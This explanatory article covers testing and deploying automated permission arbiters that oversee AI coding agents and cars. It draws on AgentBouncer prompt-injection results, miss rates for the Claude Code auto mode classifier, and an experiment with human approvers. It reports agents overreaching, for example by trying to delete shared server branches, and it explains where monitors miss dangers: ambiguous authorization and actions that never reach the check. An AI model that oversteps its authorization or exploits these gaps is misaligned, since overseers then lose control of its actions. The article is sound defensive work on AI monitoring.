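AgentBouncer's fixed rules permit 60 kinds of routine access, and its arbiter can grant exceptions for everything else. This is riskier than letting an arbiter only deny requests. With the arbiter removed and every request outside those 60 kinds denied, none of the 340 attacks succeeded, so all 36 attacks that succeeded with the arbiter in place depended on a permission it had granted. In 2 of the 36, the software reused an earlier permission too broadly. An attacker who fools an arbiter that may only deny requests can disrupt the agent's work but can't gain access that the rules would have refused.

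**Leaving the final check to fixed rules can block legitimate work.** In the same experiment, removing the arbiter cut the share of normal tasks the agent solved from 72.94 percent to 8.24 percent, because the rules blocked it from changing any files. One competing system, whose rules try to recognize attacks, refused every command that ran Python. About a quarter of the agent's legitimate tool calls failed as a result, yet 89 percent of the attacks hidden inside a tool still succeeded.

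Fixed rules work best when they cover either routine actions or a few actions that are never acceptable. AgentBouncer's list of routine permissions handled about 97 percent of the decisions in a normal task. The software reused earlier verdicts for nearly all the rest, so the arbiter decided fewer than 8 of about 28,000 requests. Users can also add prohibitions that the arbiter cannot lift. In a car, a comparable rule could forbid the arbiter from cancelling emergency braking when two independent sensors report an object in the lane. But the rule has to cover the right dangers, unlike Gilpin's threat rule, which ignored stationary objects.

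### When stopping is itself dangerous

Two of these limits assume that the developer knows which action is safer, and abstaining also needs a safe default. Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing, even though it usually seems the obvious choice. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and braking hard for spray on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the records split between the old system and the new one.

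The developer therefore has to define the safer action for each situation: clear the tracks on the crossing, slow down gradually on the motorway, and finish or undo the current step in the database. The developer should set these actions in a fixed table, because an arbiter that can decide what counts as safer can justify almost any action. Choosing from the table requires information, such as whether the car is on a crossing, and that information can also be wrong. If it is missing, the car needs another default, and any default will be wrong in some places.

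It helps if the arbiter decides while stopping is still harmless. A car can wait before a crossing until the road beyond is clear, and an agent can ask for approval before it moves the first record. Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer, which refuses single requests before they run, with a monitor that watched what programs did and shut them down if it judged an action unsafe. In 24 attacks the shutdown took effect only after all the damage was done, and in another 37 after part of it was. The monitor's false alarms were also more disruptive, since each one made the whole tool call fail, whereas programs can often continue without a request that AgentBouncer refuses. AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one request in 3.42 percent of legitimate tool calls, but only 0.25 percent of legitimate calls failed as a result.

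## Measure how often the arbiter misses, before and after release

A developer who has chosen the arbiter's input and limited its powers still needs to know how many real dangers it misses. Anthropic has published such figures for auto mode, the arbiter in its coding agent Claude Code, so this section uses it as an example.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer before most of these actions. In auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, allows or blocks them instead. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal sessions in recent versions start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has changed the setting.

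Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the design. Fixed rules approve routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first stage, it answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully in writing, and its second verdict is final.

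The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the results worse. Giving the classifier only the proposed actions led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' real requests and misses on two sets of dangerous actions. One set contained real overreaching actions, in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorized. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The other set contained synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company. Anthropic published no intervals, so the ones in the last column come from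 applying a standard formula, given below, to its percentages.

| Cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real requests | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The second stage, where the classifier writes out its reasoning, removes about 95 percent of the false alarms. It also allows dangerous actions that the first stage blocked. The written reasoning may not be the only cause, because the second stage also drops the instruction to block when in doubt. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

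If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 requests the second stage prevents about 809 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. By the expected-cost formula, that is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns that the classifier blocked the action and looks for another way. Losing a production database is surely more than 780 times as bad as a retry, but losing a scratch file isn't. A team could therefore keep the stricter first stage for the few kinds of action that do irreversible damage.

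### The experiment with human approvers

The 17 percent miss rate is best judged against human review, which also misses dangerous commands. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, and the classifier judged the same commands.

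The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent) and the classifier caught 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

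Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

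The experiment has several limits. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so an engineer guarding a production system would probably do better. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is a poor guide to borderline ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. It also doesn't report how often either side raised false alarms in this experiment, and a tester who refused every request would have scored 100 percent. Even so, no plausible correction would close the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent for people who click through dozens of requests an hour.

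Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't apply to ordinary use.

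### Why such different miss rates can all be right

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They found a miss rate of 81.0 percent, far higher than Anthropic's figures of 5.7, 11 and 17 percent, and attribute the difference to the workload. All four rates are for one product within about five months. They can all be right, because a miss rate depends on both the arbiter and the cases it judges.

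An arbiter's miss rate depends partly on which cases are in the test set. Suppose an arbiter misses 5 percent of clear-cut dangers and 80 percent of ambiguous ones. On a test set with 10 percent ambiguous cases, its miss rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80, or 12.5 percent. On a set where half the cases are ambiguous, the same arbiter misses 42.5 percent. The auto mode test sets differ in this way, because sending private data to an outside address is usually wrong whatever the user said, while an overreaching action is dangerous only if the user didn't authorize it.

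The measured miss rate also depends on how a team finds its cases. Anthropic's 52 real actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so a dangerous action that nobody noticed could not be in the set. If such actions are also harder for the classifier to recognize, the true miss rate is higher than 17 percent.

Coverage is the other reason. An arbiter can't stop an action that never reaches it. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that the arbiter reviews and m its miss rate on those. If nothing else stops the rest, the miss rate of the whole system is:

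system miss rate = (1 − s) + s × m

With m at 17 percent, the system misses 17 percent of the dangers if the arbiter reviews all of them, but about 34 percent if it reviews only 80 percent. In auto mode, fixed rules approve some actions before the classifier runs, and users can write rules that do the same. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can review them later through version control, but that is a different safeguard and needs its own test. *Configure auto mode*, Anthropic's manual for these settings, describes an option that sends every shell command to the classifier, which adds delay.

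A team that reports a miss rate should state where the cases came from, what share of them were ambiguous, and whether the denominator includes actions the arbiter never saw.

### How many cases are enough

Anthropic's 17 percent corresponds to about 9 misses in 52. (It may be an average over repeated runs, because the first stage's 6.6 percent is not a whole number of actions out of 52.) The true rate could be quite different, and a confidence interval gives the range that is reasonably compatible with the result. Wilson's formula works well for small samples. If r is the observed rate in n cases, the 95 percent interval is:

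(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 9 misses in 52 cases, this gives 19.6 percent plus or minus 10.2 points, so the arbiter's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The arbiter in the earlier car example missed 2 of 20 obstacles, and its interval runs from 3 to 30 percent.

An arbiter can get through a test without a miss and still have a miss rate above zero. If its miss rate is m, it gets through n independent cases without a miss with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after such a test, which is about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 cases without a miss, and 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. These cases have to be both dangerous and hard. Adding 10,000 harmless requests makes the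 estimate of false alarms more precise, but not the estimate of misses.

A good arbiter can fail such a test by bad luck. One that misses 0.2 percent of dangers, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. A larger test can allow a few misses and still show that the rate is below 1 percent.

| Dangerous cases | Misses allowed | Chance that an arbiter with a 0.2% miss rate passes |
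|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it begins with 299 cases, sees a miss and then extends the test to 473, a bad arbiter gets a second chance to pass, and the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

All of these numbers assume that the cases are independent, meaning that a miss on one doesn't make a miss on another more likely. Test sets often break this assumption, because it is much easier to write ten variations of a scenario than ten scenarios. For example, the August 2026 article describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs to see whether instructions planted in web pages and other content could make the agent do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be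 below 0.4 percent. But they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If a scenario's runs all tend to end the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 72, and the limit is about 4 percent. The test also shows little about how much the arbiter helped, because only 0.09 percent of the attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without auto mode.

The formula that converts correlated votes into effective votes also works for correlated cases. If the cases come in groups of k and the results within a group have correlation ρ:

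effective cases = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) has 500 scenarios in which an agent might overreach on a harmless task, divided into 24 types of about 21 scenarios each. If results within a type have a correlation of even 0.1, the 500 scenarios give only as much information as about 167 independent ones. Zero misses would then show that the arbiter's miss rate is below about 1.8 percent, instead of 0.6 percent. Adding new types lowers this bound much more than adding variations of the old ones.

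### Insert realistic faults and keep some of them back

To get hundreds of dangerous cases, the team can start from recordings of normal operation and change one thing in each. For the car, a tester can add the laser returns and image of a ladder to a recorded drive and replay it through the whole system. For a software agent, the tester can replace one proposed action in a real session with one that goes beyond the user's request. If the tester inserts the fault before the fixed rules run, rather than directly into the arbiter's input, the test also measures coverage.

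The faults should resemble the ones the system will meet. Gilpin's randomly corrupted labels were easy to produce, but a real camera is more likely to confuse a pedestrian with a cyclist than with a traffic cone. The team can start with its own incident log, then use published scenarios for dangers it hasn't yet experienced. *Overeager Coding Agents* varies whether the prompt states what the user has authorized. Similarly, to test an arbiter with auto mode's weakness, the team can present the same action with and without the user's clear permission. The arbiter should allow the action only with that permission.

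Someone then has to decide which actions count as dangerous, and the rule they use can change the result. *SNARE* (2026) measures overreach by coding agents and counts any unrequested change to the files, including deletions. A rule that counted only added files would undercount some types of overreach. Two people should label each case separately, without seeing the arbiter's verdict, and the team should report how often they disagree.

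Part of the set has to stay hidden from the people who improve the arbiter. Otherwise, they will fix the cases they have seen, and the score will improve more than the arbiter does. Anthropic did this in a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic never saw. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. A hidden set gradually loses its value because developers learn something about it from each round of results, so the team needs to keep adding new cases.

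### Run the arbiter silently beside the old rule

To see how the arbiter behaves on ordinary traffic, which inserted faults can't show, the team can run it in normal operation without letting it act. The system keeps following the old rule, and the software records what the arbiter would have done. In the car, the old rule might be to brake at every disagreement. The arbiter's "trust the camera" verdicts then cause no harm, and the team can check them against the recording.

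Reviewers can focus on cases where the arbiter and the old rule differ, and add a random sample of those where they agree. A silent trial gives a good estimate of false alarms within days but takes much longer to estimate misses. Collecting 300 real obstacles takes about 15,000 sensor disagreements if 2 percent of them involve one, and collecting 300 dangerous requests takes about 300,000 requests if one in 1,000 is dangerous.

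A team without that many labels can compare the arbiter with a stronger monitor. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations for misuse. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. This kind of comparison is an inexpensive way to notice that a monitor has become worse. But the remaining 22 percent is a miss rate only relative to the stronger classifier, which can also be wrong.

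A silent trial also can't show how the rest of the system will react to the arbiter. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent tries something else, and the classifier has to judge that too. In a silent trial, nothing is blocked, so the agent never makes that second attempt. People may also give an agent riskier work once they no longer have to approve each step. The next stage should therefore be a limited release, for example to a few vehicles or one engineering team, with the old rule kept as a fallback.

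### Audit approvals as well as alarms

After release, people notice alarms because alarms interrupt them, but misses are among the approvals, which nobody has a reason to open. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713. A team that examined only the 7 refusals could not find any misses.

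The audit should include a random sample of approvals, among them those that the arbiter gave with high confidence. From such a sample, the team can estimate the miss rate in use:

miss rate = dangers approved / (dangers approved + dangers blocked)

In a hypothetical month with 100,000 requests, the arbiter blocks 480, and reviewers find that 80 of those blocks were justified. They also read a random sample of 5,000 of the 99,520 approvals and find one dangerous action. At that rate, about 20 of all the approvals would be dangerous, for a miss rate of 20 / (20 + 80), or 20 percent. But because the sample contained only one dangerous approval, the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 1 and 58 percent.

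Reviewers can narrow the range by reading more approvals, but choosing them better takes less work. They can read every approved action of the most dangerous kinds, such as deletions on a production system, and a small share of the rest, then weight each finding to account for how likely it was to be sampled. In the car, they can give priority to approvals after which a passenger or another car braked within a few seconds. They still have to check some of the rest purely at random, because any dangerous kinds of action that nobody has thought of will be there.

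Reviewers should judge each approval before they read the arbiter's explanation, for the same reason as in the accuracy tests. Auto mode now gives them little to read because, according to Anthropic, the classifier in most sessions scores the severity of an action and returns the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written reason.

### Retest after every change

That switch to a score is one of many changes to auto mode since March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September, Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 5 as the default, with other models used in some configurations. The classifier now also reads the project's instruction file and, before some destructive commands, a summary of unsaved work. Many of its rules have changed too. For example, newer versions normally allow direct uploads to a project's main branch, which earlier ones blocked. The 17 percent figure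 from March therefore comes from a system that most users no longer run.

The team should retest the arbiter after any change to the model, the prompt, the rules or a subsystem. Updating the lidar software can alter the arbiter's miss rate even if the arbiter is unchanged, because different disagreements will reach it. If a supplier can change the model remotely, the team should record the model version with every verdict and rerun a small fixed set of cases each day to detect unannounced changes.

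The most efficient comparison runs the old and new versions on the same cases and counts only the verdicts that differ. If the versions are equally good, then when exactly one of them is right, it is equally likely to be either. The exact McNemar test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur by chance. Suppose the new version catches 12 dangers that the old one missed, and misses 6 that the old one caught. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 24 percent of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the new version is better. The 6 new misses are still worth reviewing, because they may have something in common.

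When a test has few cases, finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that they are equal. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested the same model in two releases of Claude Code, a year apart, on 45 programming tasks. The older release solved 34, and the 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from 61 to 86 percent. A test of that size could miss a large drop in safety.

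### Results that should stop a release

The team should write down its limits before the final test, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards. The most important limit applies to the upper end of the interval for the miss rate on severe dangers, not to the observed rate. If the upper end is above the limit, the release should stop, even if the only problem is that the test was too small.

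The limit on the miss rate comes from comparing the arbiter with the old rule. In the car example, where a missed obstacle counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the arbiter must miss fewer than about 4.7 percent of obstacles to do better than always braking. With 2 misses in 20 cases, the upper end of the estimated range for its miss rate is 30 percent, so this arbiter can't be used on the road. To qualify, it would have to handle about 65 independent obstacles without a miss.

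Whether auto mode's miss rate is acceptable depends on what it replaces. A 5 percent limit on missed overreaching actions would have ruled out the March version, but that version was a large improvement over an agent that runs every command unchecked. The testers in August missed 86 percent of the planted commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

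Three other findings should stop a release whatever the average miss rate:

- A severe kind of danger reaches neither the arbiter nor any other check.
- The arbiter allows an action that the team has declared never acceptable. Such an action needs a fixed rule, and a better prompt is not a substitute.
- The arbiter raises so many false alarms in the silent trial that people are likely to switch it off. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off the permission requests or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

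The same limits should apply after release. If an audit or retest shows that the arbiter has broken one of them, the old rule should take over again until the team finds the cause. This requires keeping the old rule installed and working.
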